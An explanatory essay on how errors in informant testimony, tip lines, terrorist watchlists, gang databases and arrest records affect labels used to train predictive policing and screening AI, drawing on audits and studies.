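Evidence about informants who testify in court looks more precise, because courts have sometimes established that the defendant was innocent. A jailhouse informant is a prisoner who claims that another prisoner confessed, usually in the hope of a lighter sentence or better conditions. The National Registry of Exonerations, which collects American convictions later overturned on new evidence of innocence, reported in 2015 that jailhouse informants had testified in about 8% of its cases. An earlier study by the Center on Wrongful Convictions at Northwestern University found a figure of 46% among 111 exonerations from death row, but it counted any witness with an incentive to lie, including people who may have committed the murder themselves.

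Neither number measures how often informants lie. The 8% is the share of known wrongful convictions that involved a jailhouse informant. To judge the informants, we would also need to know how often they testify when the defendant is guilty, and I know of no reliable count. The 8% is evidence against them only if they appear in a smaller share of sound convictions for the same crimes, and it would be strong evidence if that share were 1%.

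The known cases are selected in another way too, because a wrongful conviction becomes known only if somebody reinvestigates it. Lawyers put the most effort into murder cases and death sentences, and prosecutors also seem to use jailhouse informants most in serious cases. The known cases may therefore overstate how much these informants contribute to wrongful convictions in general. The figures are also a poor guide to the tip line, because a jailhouse informant speaks about someone already in custody and expects something in return, while the woman who called about her colleague may have named a man the FBI had never heard of.

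### What patrols cannot see

That ability to bring in someone new is the best argument for using tips. Police patrols find what is visible from the street, but a man who plans to attack his workplace may do nothing unusual in public, and only the people he talks to could warn anyone. Much the same is true of abuse at home or fraud inside a company. For offences like these, a file built only from what patrols find could have a miss rate close to 100%. Adding tips lowers the miss rate, even if it also adds many false positives.

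Kash Patel claims that the FBI prevented a massacre at a school in North Carolina because it received a tip and used AI to triage it. If he is right, this is a case that patrols would probably have missed. But the case doesn't show whether examiners would have found the tip without the model, or how many serious tips the model has pushed down the queue.

Tips also miss some offences. Someone who lives alone and talks to nobody gives others little to report, and people who distrust the police may not call even when they are frightened. A developer who combines tips with patrol records will cover more offences than with either alone, but the absence of tips about a person is still weak evidence that the person is harmless.

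### ICE's tip line

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses AI on its tips differently. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the 2025 inventory of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, describes a system bought from the software company Palantir and in operation since May 2025. A large language model writes a short English summary of each web tip and recommends a case category from a fixed list. ICE analysts then review the tip.

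The models are commercial products trained on public data and, according to the entry, had no additional training on agency data. So unlike the FBI's model, which learned from its examiners' decisions, the system has not learned from ICE's past decisions about which tips to pursue. The risk comes from ranking and wording rather than from learned labels.

Someone might submit a tip in Spanish saying that a restaurant owner has several workers living upstairs. If the model summarises this as possible human trafficking and recommends that category, the tip may move ahead of others, and an analyst will read it with trafficking in mind. The analyst can click a button to translate the fuller description, but may rely on the summary when in a hurry. If the fixed list of categories has none for a tip that describes no offence, the model will have to label the tip with an offence or leave the category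 blank.

DHS classifies the system as "not high-impact", which exempts it from the stricter safeguards federal policy requires for high-impact uses. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up* argues that tools that summarise or sort tips can determine what investigators read first, or whether they read it at all, and so are not harmless office software. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

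ICE's labels could also become a problem later. Each time an analyst accepts a category the language model recommended, the file gains a record that looks like a human judgement. If ICE ever trains a new model on those records, that model will learn partly from the language model's recommendations.

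## Watchlists and gang databases, and how often they are wrong

Suppose FBI agents open an international terrorism investigation into the man from the tip. In the years before 2009, bureau policy gave agents ten working days to nominate the subject of such an investigation for the terrorist watchlist, even if the investigation was only preliminary, according to the Justice Department inspector general's report *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009). Two weeks into the case, the agents may know little more than the woman told them. The man gets a positive label because the FBI is investigating whether he is dangerous, and someone has to remember to remove it if he turns out not to be.

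### How a name gets on the list

The US government created the terrorist watchlist in 2004 by merging several agencies' separate lists. The FBI maintains it through the Threat Screening Center, formerly the Terrorist Screening Center. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), intelligence and federal law enforcement agencies nominate people. If the suspected threat has a foreign link, the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) reviews the nomination first. Only the FBI can nominate someone for purely domestic terrorism. The Threat Screening Center decides whether to accept every nomination.

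People are usually put on the terrorist watchlist on reasonable suspicion that they have engaged in terrorism, are engaging in it or intend to, which includes preparing or aiding it. American police need stronger grounds than this to make an arrest. Coin Center's *The FBI wants to use predictive AI for its watchlist* notes that, according to the FBI, nobody is listed solely because of race, religion or beliefs protected by the First Amendment. Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, by lawyers who had written a critical report for the Brennan Center in 2023, argues that the word "solely" offers little protection, because a nomination could rest almost entirely on someone's religion if the nominator added one other factor.

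Some people are on the list although they don't meet the standard. GAO describes a category of "watchlist exceptions" for people whom the government does not reasonably suspect of terrorism but who are connected to known or suspected terrorists. A suspect's brother might be one. The consequences are milder than for other entries (a citizen may lose access to faster airport screening, for example), and immigration officials may have good reason to want the names. But a developer who gives everyone on the watchlist a label of 1 would teach a model that the brother is a terrorist, which the government does not claim.

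The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, published a study of the watchlist in January 2025. The study lists 79,700 accepted additions and 7,400 rejected nominations for 2022. If both numbers count the same kind of request, reviewers rejected about 8.5%. Some of those nominations may have failed for reasons other than weak evidence, such as a missing date of birth, because a nomination also needs enough personal details for a screener to recognise the person. The low rejection rate could mean that nominators were careful or that reviewers approved nearly everything.

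The board counted about 1.1 million people on the list, including roughly 6,000 Americans. Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023) reported a much higher figure from a CBS investigation, and the difference may come from the date or the method of counting. At the end of 2008 the list held more than 1.1 million *identities*, but many people had several, under different aliases or spellings, and the screening center put the number of people at about 400,000. The number of people on the list nearly tripled over the next sixteen years, but comparing the 1.1 million identities with the 1.1 million people would suggest that it had not grown.

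### Nominations that nobody meant to make

Many entries from the list's early years did not go through the formal procedure. The inspector general found more than 62,000 records that the FBI had processed for people it was not investigating for terrorism. About 50,000 of these were for military detainees, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq. The military had classified the detainees as known or suspected terrorists by its own criteria, and the FBI's fingerprint division forwarded their names without reviewing each one. Officials there saw their role as passing the names along. NCTC, which received the names, worried about how little information came with them and about who was responsible for the records.

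FBI hostage rescue teams also took fingerprints on missions abroad, and the fingerprint division turned these into watchlist nominations. Team officials told the auditors they had not known this. In an earlier audit, the inspector general had found that NCTC was treating FBI intelligence reports as nominations, although the FBI had meant most of them only as information for other agencies.

Officials' incentives to apply positive labels can't explain these entries, because the people who supplied the information didn't know they were labelling anyone. The entries are a problem for developers because they look like all the others. A "source" column would list the FBI for a detainee whom no FBI employee had assessed, so an estimate of how careful FBI nominators were would partly measure the military's standards in Afghanistan.

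### What the audits counted

A watchlist record can be wrong in at least four ways. It may contain a wrong detail, such as a misspelt name. It may be out of date because the reason for the listing no longer applies. A screener may match it to the wrong traveller. Or the person may never have met the standard for listing. Newspapers and campaigners tend to include all of these in the "error rate", but only the last is over-labelling, meaning a positive label that the evidence never supported.

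The best-known percentages come from the oversight board, GAO and two inspector general audits, the 2009 one and a 2007 audit of the screening center.

| Figure | What the auditors counted | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| 38% of 105 records (2007) | Records with errors or inconsistencies that the center's own checks had missed | Mostly wrong details |
| 35% of 68,669 FBI identities (2009) | Records filed under outdated or non-terrorism case types | Wrong case type, often a stale record |
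| 72% of 85 closed cases (2009) | People whom the FBI removed late | Stale record |
| About 40% of potential matches (2025) | Travellers and others who turned out not to be the listed person | Mistaken match |
| 88 of 268 listed people who complained (2025) | People whom the agencies removed | Mixed |

The inspector general found that nearly 24,000 of the 68,669 identities on the terror watchlist that came from the FBI, excluding those from its fingerprint division, belonged to cases without a current terrorism designation. This 35% became famous through an ACLU press release, *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist*, but the inspector general had not found that 35% of the entries were false. Some of the cases might have had an outdated code while agents were still working on them.

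The auditors therefore examined a sample of the records. In three field offices, 261 such identities belonged to 101 people. The FBI was still investigating 39 of these people or could otherwise justify listing them. Three were special cases, one of them the result of a faulty data import. For the remaining 59, the FBI had closed the case or could give no justification, and it removed them from the list. They had stayed on it for an average of 1,112 days after their cases closed. Two of them were dead, and screening personnel had encountered ten of the others, or their names, 49 times in that period.

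If the same proportion held for all 24,000 records, about 14,000 would have had no justification, which is a fifth of the FBI identities in the audit. This estimate is rough because the 101 people came from only 29 investigations in three cities. It is also a poor measure of over-labelling, because the auditors thought many of these people had been on the list for good reason until their cases closed. A model trained on a snapshot of the list would still receive their labels, along with those of people agents were investigating at the time.

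In 61 of the 85 closed cases, the FBI took an average of 60 days to remove the person from the watchlist, and in seven more it had not removed the person at all, contrary to its policy. Agents often didn't know whether to submit the removal form before or after headquarters approved the closure, and some did not treat removal as a priority.

Agents were often late in nominating people for the watchlist, and sometimes did not nominate them at all. In 32 of 216 investigations (15%), agents had not nominated someone they were supposed to, and 78% of the nominations that auditors timed were late. The late ones took an average of 42 days. One agent said he had forgotten the paperwork. Officials who feared only missing a terrorist would be quick to add people to the list as well as slow to remove them. The blame an agent would face for a miss was evidently not always enough to get a form filled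 in, and some of the list's errors come from ordinary disorganisation. The 15% is the share of investigations with an unlisted subject, not a miss rate, and no one knows how many of those subjects were terrorists.

Errors in a record do harm partly by causing mistaken matches. The auditors found 12 open cases in which an agent had discovered a new identifier, such as a passport number, and in eight of them the agent had not added it to the watchlist. Without the identifier, a border officer has more trouble telling the suspect from another man with the same name. Missing identifiers may be one reason that about 40% of initial matches fail, though common names would cause many failures even if every record were complete.

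When a match turns out to be wrong, the screening agencies can prevent the traveller from being mismatched again. Customs officers create an override record, and the airport security agency, TSA, adds the person to a "Cleared List". The agencies keep these corrections in their own systems. If a developer trained a model on the initial alerts without the later decisions, about four in ten positive cases would involve the wrong person. That figure does not count any people who were matched correctly but should not have been on the list.

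Police encounters could help correct records, because officers who stop someone with a possible match are supposed to contact the screening center, which confirms or rules out the match. But 12 of the 26 police agencies that GAO interviewed in four states said their officers did not report such encounters consistently.

### Complaints and removals

People on the government's watchlist usually have no way to find out. The government neither confirms nor denies a listing, except to Americans on the No Fly List who complain after being refused boarding. It argues, plausibly, that suspects who knew they were listed could destroy evidence or change their plans. But this secrecy also prevents the people best placed to spot a mistake from seeing the record.

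Travellers who repeatedly have trouble at screening can write to DHS TRIP, the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme. GAO counted about 20,000 inquiries from citizens and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 concerned the watchlist, of which 268 came from people on the list and 21 from people whom screeners had confused with someone on it. The agencies removed 88 of the 268 from the list, about a third, and moved nine more to a less restrictive part of it.

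In 2022, 370 applicants believed that they were on the watchlist, and nine of them, about 2%, were right. Believing that you are on the watchlist is weak evidence that you are, since TSA also picks people at random for extra searches. The 268 people counted over 22 months are a different group, because all of them were on the list, whether or not they suspected it. They had complained about things like extra searches or a rejected application for faster border clearance. People who were on the list and complained had roughly a one in three chance of coming off.

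That third could be higher or lower than the share of the whole list that is wrong. People who know they have done nothing wrong are probably more likely to write to Homeland Security than people planning an attack, so the complainants may include an unusually large share of innocent people. But the agencies that review a complaint helped to make the listing, and caution may lead them to keep doubtful entries. A removal also doesn't always mean the listing was a mistake. GAO gives the example of someone who no longer meets the criteria because they have cut ties with a known suspect.

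People on the No Fly List can also ask why they were listed and submit evidence. Nine people asked why in the same period. By its end, the government had moved one to a lower category, and the other eight were still waiting. A lawsuit can be quicker. When the screening center learns that someone who has complained is also suing, it gives the agencies concerned ten days to send updates that might change the person's status. This may be why the government has sometimes removed people soon after they sued, including some who said agents had listed them for refusing to become informants.

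### Why nobody knows the precision of the list

No one has published a measurement of the watchlist's label precision or its false-label rate, α. Each audit compared records with other records or with the rules for keeping them, and none established which people in the records were terrorists.

We can at least put a ceiling on α for Americans. If about 6,000 of some 340 million are on the list, then fewer than two innocent Americans in 100,000 are on it, even if all 6,000 are innocent. The ceiling is low only because the list is short. As with the customs file, the totals don't determine precision, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

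A watchlist's precision can mean the share of people on it who meet the reasonable-suspicion standard, or the share who are involved in terrorism. Suppose a 20% chance of involvement meets that standard, and officials list only people with that chance and never make a clerical error. The list is then 100% precise by the first measure and 20% precise by the second. An auditor could estimate the first by rereading the files for a random sample of entries. A model meant to find terrorists needs labels that are precise in the second sense, but measuring that requires knowing what the people did or would have done, which is often unknowable for a list meant to prevent attacks.

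### The government's case

The government defends a long list by pointing to the danger of leaving a name off. The inspector general criticised the FBI for failing to remove people from the list, but gave more prominence to the people it had failed to add. While the bureau was processing nine late nominations, people with matching names tried to cross the US border at least ten times. Seven months after the audit, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. His father had warned an American embassy, and his name was in NCTC's larger database, but he was not on the watchlist. Officials later loosened the criteria for the No Fly List, which more than doubled in a year to about 21,000 names, the Associated Press reported in 2012.

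Analysts at NCTC or the FBI vet each nomination to the watchlist before the screening center reviews it again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024). The government says it also reviews the entries on Americans every year. Agencies have sometimes made large cuts, as when a review around the time of the 2007 audit reduced the No Fly List from about 72,000 records to about 34,000. For most people on the wider list, the government intends closer screening at the airport or the border, and a small chance of stopping a bombing may well justify that.

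But it is hard to say how well the reviews work. Just Security quotes the oversight board as confirming that the government "prioritizes acquiring new terrorism information over reviewing the existing information". The board urged the agencies to adopt consistent procedures for periodic reviews, which suggests they had none. The board's critics complain that it never asked for measures of whether the list is useful. The board is also less able to follow up. President Trump dismissed its Democratic members days after the report came out, and by April 2026 it had a single member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

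Even if the government is right about all of this, it has defended the list as a screening tool, and that defense doesn't show that the entries are good training labels.

### Gang databases

Local police keep similar databases on gangs. These are easier to audit than a classified list because an outsider can compare an entry with the field card or arrest report that officers based it on.

In 2016, California's state auditor checked entries in CalGang, a database of more than 150,000 people shared by police across the state, against the files behind them. To add someone, officers generally needed two items from a list of criteria, such as admitting membership, having a gang tattoo, wearing gang clothing or spending time with known gang members. The auditor examined 100 people at four agencies and found that the files did not support the entry for 13 of them. Of the 563 individual criteria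 recorded for these people, 131 (23 percent) lacked adequate support.

Of the audits discussed here, this one comes closest to counting people who never met the standard. With only 100 people, the true share of such people could easily be anywhere from about 8% to 21%, even if the sample was random. For each of the other 87, an officer had two supported criteria, which might be wearing a red cap and spending an afternoon with a cousin, so they are not confirmed gang members.

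The criterion about associating with known gang members also lets one false label help produce another. Suppose officers enter Luis by mistake. His friend Marco, whom they see with him on the street, now meets one criterion, and wearing a red cap would meet a second. If Marco is added, everyone who spends time with him meets one of the two criteria needed. Officers could follow the rules exactly after the first mistake and still add a whole circle of friends because of it. The terrorist watchlist's exceptions for associates carry a similar risk, although the government at least marks those associates as a separate category.

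The auditor also found 42 people who, according to their records, were less than a year old when police added them to the database, 28 of them for admitting that they were gang members. The most likely explanation is a wrong date of birth, so these may be adults and even actual gang members, but nobody had noticed the errors. More than 600 people had deletion dates well beyond the five-year limit, many of them over a century away. Records with such distant dates will stay in the training data for as long as anyone keeps the database.

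Chicago's police had no single gang database but drew on several sets of records. The city's inspector general reported in 2019 that one of them, the cards that officers fill in after an arrest, designated more than 134,000 people as gang members. About 95% of them were Black or Latino. That proportion depends on who was in a gang and whom the police arrested, as well as on the officers' accuracy, so it can't show by itself how many labels were false. A more direct problem is that the police had not recorded a specific gang or a reason for more than 15,000 of the people, and nobody can check a label without a reason. Some cards gave a person's occupation as "scum bag" or "bum", which suggests that officers filled them in carelessly, though it doesn't make the gang label false.

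Chicago police records linked Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez to two rival gangs, so at least one of those labels was almost certainly wrong. Immigration agents arrested him at home in 2017, and he was injured in the raid. He sued, and the city acknowledged that it could not verify that he belonged to a gang. More than 500 outside agencies had been able to search the city's gang records, so deleting a name in Chicago would not have removed it from files it had already been copied into. In a 2021 follow-up, the inspector general found that the police had made little progress on a promised replacement for the gang database, and a civilian oversight commission voted to end the database in 2023.

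London's Metropolitan Police set up its Gangs Violence Matrix after the riots of 2011 and gave each person on it an automated harm score. Amnesty International reported in *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018) that it listed 3,806 people in late 2017, and that 40% of them had a score of zero. Those entries were not necessarily mistakes, because the Matrix was also supposed to cover people at risk of becoming victims. But including them makes the Matrix worse as training data, because a boy who was stabbed and the boy who stabbed him could have the same label. The UK's data protection regulator found in 2018 that the police did not distinguish clearly between victims and offenders, and that some boroughs kept informal lists of people they had taken off the Matrix.

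A review for the Mayor of London was more favourable, finding that people tended to offend less after police added them to the Matrix. Closer attention may have caused the drop, but police tend to add people just after a violent spell, and many people calm down after such a spell whether or not they are listed. After a legal challenge, the Metropolitan Police accepted in 2022 that the Matrix had operated unlawfully, and it replaced the system in 2024.

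### Accusations of invented gang members

The errors the auditor found in CalGang could all have come from carelessness, but Los Angeles prosecutors later accused police of falsifying records. In 2020 they charged six officers over field interview cards, the forms from which the department took many of its gang entries. According to the prosecutors, officers had written that people admitted to gang membership when body-camera video showed that they had denied it or had not been asked.

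Charges do not establish guilt, and even six convictions would not give a rate of false entries, because investigators began with officers they already suspected. The accusations are still informative about one kind of label, the admission of gang membership. An officer writes the record of an admission, and without the video, an invented admission looks the same in the data as a real one. This matters because an admission looks like the best evidence on the CalGang list, and a developer might reasonably give it more weight than a tattoo or a cap, since it is supposed to come from the person concerned.

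The case began when a mother learned from a police letter that officers had identified her son as a gang member, and she complained. In 2016, the state auditor had found that two of the four agencies, including Los Angeles, had failed to send proper notices for more than 70% of the young people whose records it checked. If the mother had received no notice, her son's entry would probably have stayed. After the allegations became public, the Los Angeles police left CalGang, and California's attorney general barred other agencies from using the records the department had contributed, about a quarter of the total. This removed the true labels along with the false ones because there was no quick way to separate them.

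### The FBI's request for predictive models

In March 2026, the Threat Screening Center asked companies what AI they could offer for its work on the watchlist. According to the public notice, FBI's *Threat Screening Center AI Enhancement* (2026), the center wants to automate "time-intensive, repeatable manual tasks" and query outside systems to fill gaps in its own information. Companies had two weeks to reply. Agencies use this type of notice, called "sources sought", to find out what is on the market, and it need not lead to a contract.

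The magazine Reason obtained a more detailed document and published parts of it in July. One of the document's six requirements is "predictive models" built on the center's existing datasets. The system should compare new data with existing records, looking for "similarity, pattern alignment, and attribute correlation", to predict where more relevant information may be found. Reason concludes that the center wants AI to help predict who might be a terrorist.

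The quoted sentence describes a more limited system than that, a model that predicts *where to look*, for example that a visa file probably holds the missing passport number of a man already on the list. The notice's emphasis on filling gaps supports this reading. If that is all the system does, the worst fault of the existing records matters less. Nobody knows how many of the people in them are dangerous, but the model's predictions wouldn't depend on that. It could even reduce mistaken matches by filling in details that agents forgot to add.

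The wording would also permit a model to flag a new traveller as similar to people on the list and direct analysts to search other databases for information about that traveller. The model would in effect have picked a suspect. Its measure of similarity would be based on everyone agencies have nominated over two decades, including people who never met the standard and people whose cases closed years ago. Analysts who search hard enough may then find something derogatory about the traveller that they would also have found about many other people had they looked.

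The request's one sensible precaution is that the models must use records "with documented source attribution", which would let the center trace a prediction back to the agency and the information behind it. In principle, the center could then leave out unexplained or expired entries before training. How much this helps depends on whether the attribution is right. In 2008, a third of the FBI identities the auditors examined had the wrong or an outdated type of case attached, and the detainees' records listed the FBI as the source of a decision the military had made. The agencies may have fixed those faults since, but no later public audit shows that they have.

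The other worry is political use. Reason reports that the center is turning from Islamist terrorism towards domestic groups that the Trump administration considers subversive. A 2025 presidential memorandum, NSPM-7, lists "anti-capitalism" and "anti-Christianity" among the common threads in recent political violence. The center's request also cites an "NSPM-7", but Reason and Coin Center both think it means a 2017 memorandum with the same abbreviation, about sharing information between agencies. Coin Center adds that the request does not mention political beliefs, but fears that a search for correlated attributes could pick them up anyway. That could happen only if the records contain beliefs or attributes associated with them. Existing entries mostly concern foreigners with suspected links to jihadist groups, and would be a poor guide to domestic violence of any kind. If agencies start to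 nominate more Americans for their politics, later versions of the model would learn from those nominations.

The FBI declined to comment to Reason, and Coin Center wrote after the Reason article that the bureau had not yet gone ahead. The bureau remains interested in such tools. In September 2026, its deputy director, Christopher Raia, described AI as a way to identify threats and act on them sooner (CBS News, *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*).

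## From an offence to an arrest record

A watchlist entry may express only a worry about what someone will do, but an arrest record should refer to something that has already happened. Suppose a man sells a bag of heroin in a park. The sale gets into police data only if someone sees or reports it, police respond, they arrest him, and an officer files the arrest. The probability of all four is a product:

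P(record | offence) = P(seen or reported) × P(response) × P(arrest) × P(arrest filed),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have taken place. One minus the product is the miss rate, β.

Small differences compound across the steps. If each of the four steps is 20% more likely for one group of offenders than for another, the first group's offences are about twice as likely to produce a record (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). An auditor who examined only one step could easily dismiss the difference as minor.

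### Equal offending, unequal patrols

Two hypothetical neighbourhoods, Eastside and Westside, each have 1,000 drug sales a year. Police patrol Eastside more heavily and see 40% of the sales there, compared with 10% in Westside. In both neighbourhoods, they respond to half of the sales they see, arrest the seller in half of those cases and file every arrest. They also arrest some people who did nothing, and make more of these mistakes where they patrol more.

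| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| Drug sales | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sales that police see | 400 | 100 |
| Sales that police respond to | 200 | 50 |
| Arrests of sellers | 100 | 25 |
| Arrests of innocent people | 40 | 10 |
| Total arrest records | 140 | 35 |

A model trained on these records would rate Eastside as four times as risky as Westside, although both have the same number of sales. The records miss most sales (β is 90% in Eastside and 97.5% in Westside), and 50 of them are of people who sold nothing.

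Deleting all 50 false arrests would fix the second error but not the first, because Eastside would still have four times as many records as Westside. Label precision is 71% in both neighbourhoods, and the 975 sales missing from Westside have no files, so an auditor who reread every arrest file would conclude that police were equally accurate in both.

Patrols matter less when an offence has a victim who can report it. Suppose the 1,000 offences were robberies, and victims in both neighbourhoods reported half of them, whether or not a patrol was nearby. Police would learn of 70% of the robberies in Eastside and 55% in Westside, and the ratio would drop from 4 to about 1.3. Victim reports are the main reason to expect arrests to be a better proxy for violence than for drug dealing.

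### Drug arrests in Seattle

Researchers need a source other than the police to find out which drug sales police miss. Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst (2006), in *Race, Drugs, and Policing*, compared the people Seattle police arrested for delivering drugs with estimates of who was delivering them. They based the estimates partly on a survey at the city's needle exchanges and on observation of two open-air drug markets.

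An earlier version, *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle* (Beckett, 2004), gives more detail. Surveyors asked people who came to exchange needles the race of whoever had supplied their drugs, and received 553 usable replies covering 909 deliveries. For heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine together, the supplier was white in 51% of deliveries and Black in 14.5%. Between January 1999 and April 2001, police made 2,146 arrests for delivery through undercover purchases, search warrants and other drug investigations. Of those arrested, 64% were Black and 18% were white.

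Much of the gap came from the high share of arrests that were for crack cocaine. Crack accounted for about 74% of the arrests but only about a third of outdoor sales, and 79% of the people arrested for delivering crack were Black. If only a third of the arrests had been for crack, and the racial mix of arrests for crack and for other drugs had stayed the same, the Black share of all arrests would have been about 37%. There was also a gap for heroin alone. Black suppliers made 7.5% of the heroin deliveries in the survey, but Black people made up 16% of heroin arrests. Beckett calculates that police were 2.8 times as likely to arrest a Black person who delivered heroin as a white person who did, though the percentages in the report give about 2.6.

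The evidence is weakest for crack. Needle exchanges serve people who inject drugs, and only 32 of those surveyed described buying crack. Black suppliers made 47% of those deliveries, so their 79% share of arrests looks high, but the sample is too small to say how high. More than half of the people approached also declined the survey. Public defenders, who had a stake in the answer, commissioned the 2004 report for a court case. The police department maintained that race did not influence its practices, according to the Seattle Times' *Report Alleges Racial Disparities In Seattle Drug Arrests*. Beckett and colleagues tested two neutral explanations, crime rates and residents' complaints, and found that neither accounted for where the police concentrated or what they focused on. The pattern also lasted. A later update by Beckett put the Black share of delivery arrests at 67% in 2005–2006.

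The Seattle research measures offences missing from the arrest records, not false arrests. About two-thirds of the delivery arrests came from "buy-busts", in which an undercover officer buys the drug, so those arrests are presumably right about the sale most of the time. Seattle's arrest file may therefore have had high label precision and still given a very misleading picture of who sold drugs in the city.

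Police must have missed the vast majority of drug deliveries. At one of the open-air markets, observers counted 394 deals in 40 hours. At that rate, the market had as many deals in eight hours as police made targeted delivery arrests citywide in an average month. Washington's law also counts sharing drugs with a friend as delivery, so the true number of offences was even higher. When police can catch only a tiny fraction of offenders, where they choose to look largely determines who gets a record.

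Research outside Seattle points the same way. The criminologist Ojmarrh Mitchell and co-authors found that Black and white people had similar chances of a drug arrest before age 17, but at 27 the odds were 235% higher for Black people than for white people, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile *Ojmarrh Mitchell*.

### Arrests for violence

Supporters of arrest data mostly concede the point about drugs and defend arrests for serious violence. A robbery victim has usually seen the robber and has a reason to call the police. Researchers can also check arrests for violence against victim surveys, which they can't do for drug arrests. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (2021) compared the people arrested with the offenders victims described to interviewers, and found no statistically significant difference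 by race for the most serious non-fatal crimes. NCJFCJ's *Race as a Factor in Juvenile Arrests* summarises an analysis of police decisions about juveniles, which found no direct evidence that race affected arrests for violence.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues examined this defence in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using records of violent offences in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016 that police agencies had submitted to the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System. These records describe the offender even when police arrest nobody, because the victim can often give a description, so the researchers could compare how often police arrested white and Black offenders for similar crimes. They found that the size and even the direction of the racial gap depended on the characteristics of the crime, and that arrest rates varied widely between places and types of offence.

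That comparison covered only offences the police knew about. In a follow-up, *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023), Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues added the earlier step of whether an offence is reported to police. They used a national survey of crime victims to estimate how the chance of a report depends on factors such as injury, weapons and the victim's age. They then applied those estimates to each offence in the police data to estimate how many similar offences police had never heard of.

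| Offence | Offender | Police learn of it | Arrest, if police know | Arrest per offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | Black | 55% | 17% | 9% |
| | White | 51% | 33% | 17% |
| Aggravated assault | Black | 63% | 40% | 25% |
| | White | 60% | 56% | 34% |
| Simple assault | Black | 47% | 38% | 18% |
| | White | 45% | 50% | 22% |
| Sex offence | Black | 21% | 22% | 5% |
| | White | 19% | 24% | 5% |

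The last column is the product of the two before it. The figures for sex offences are very uncertain because victims report so few of them. For robbery and assault, police were more likely to make an arrest when the offender was white, the opposite of the pattern in Seattle's drug arrests.

This difference could arise even if each police force treated Black and white offenders alike. Suppose police make arrests for 30% of assaults in a big city and 60% in a small town, regardless of race. If 800 of the city's 1,000 offenders and 200 of the town's 1,000 are Black, and the rest are white, the combined arrest rates are 36% for Black offenders and 54% for white ones. Once the researchers adjusted for characteristics of the crime and the police agency, the racial gap nearly vanished for assaults and sex offences. For robbery, the odds of an arrest remained 23% higher when the offender was white.

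The defence holds up fairly well on race, at least in the national totals, but it is weaker in two other respects. Only about one violent offence in five led to an arrest, so a person with no arrest for violence may still have been violent. The chance of arrest also depended on the attacker's relationship to the victim. After an aggravated assault, the odds of an arrest were nearly twice as high if the attacker was the victim's partner, presumably because the victim could name him. A model trained on these arrests would underestimate the risk posed by people who attack strangers.

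A supporter could answer that frequent offenders get caught eventually. If each offence has a 20% chance of leading to an arrest, and the chances are independent, someone who commits five has a 67% chance of at least one arrest. If the chance per offence is 1%, which might be too high for drug sales, it is only 5%. Arrests for violence are therefore much better than arrests for drug sales at identifying repeat offenders, and may be good enough for a score meant to find them.

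None of these figures covers the arrest of innocent people. The 2023 study counts an offence as solved if police arrested somebody for it, and does not address wrongful arrests.

### Planted evidence and unlawful searches

In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford identified 13 American jurisdictions that had used predictive policing and where investigators or courts had dealt with corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved. They compared the dates and found that in nine of the jurisdictions, the software appeared to have used data from the period of misconduct.

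Police misconduct could add false records to the data and keep true ones out. Investigations in Baltimore found that officers had planted evidence and falsified reports. In New York, a former detective testified that officers had fabricated drug charges against innocent people to meet arrest quotas. New York commanders had also gone to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints.

The connection between misconduct and software is much firmer in some places than in others:

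- In Chicago, Richardson and colleagues conclude that tainted data went directly into the city's system. The police had a "heat list" of roughly 400 people whom they expected to be involved in violence, based on locations and arrest data, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. One of them, a man named McDaniel, had no violent criminal record when officers came to his door.
- In New Orleans, the evidence of misconduct was extensive, and the researchers infer an "extremely high risk" that such data had entered a predictive system or would do so.
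- In Maricopa County, Arizona, there was strong evidence of bias against Latino residents, but the public could not find out what data the software used. Police in the cities of Mesa and Glendale had predictive systems, while the best-known court findings concerned the county sheriff's office, a separate agency.

Overlapping dates show that a system was exposed to bad records, but they don't show how many there were or whether they changed its predictions. Richardson and colleagues don't estimate what share of the labels were false in any of the 13 jurisdictions.

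A record from an illegal search can still be true. If officers search a man without legal grounds and report finding a gun, the record is accurate if he was carrying it and false if they planted it. A court may throw out the case either way, and a developer who deletes every such record will lose some correct labels. But even if the developer keeps only the accurate records, the data will be biased if officers search one group more than others.

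### Victims' reports as a substitute

Vendors of predictive policing software respond to much of this by saying they don't train on arrests. PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, said it left out arrests, drug offences and traffic citations. The makers of a rival product, HunchLab, said their crime data came from victims' reports. Since victims decide whether to call, patrols should have less influence on the data.

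*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested this in a simulation of Bogotá. The city's chamber of commerce had surveyed about 10,000 residents across 19 districts on whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had reported it. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of respondents had been victims in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of those victims had gone to the police.

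Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate, 18%, and the lowest reporting rate, 13%. Multiplying the two gives about 23 reports per 1,000 residents. In Kennedy, 13% of residents were victims and 28% of those reported it, or about 36 reports per 1,000. Usaquén therefore had fewer reports per resident than Kennedy, even though it had more victims per resident.

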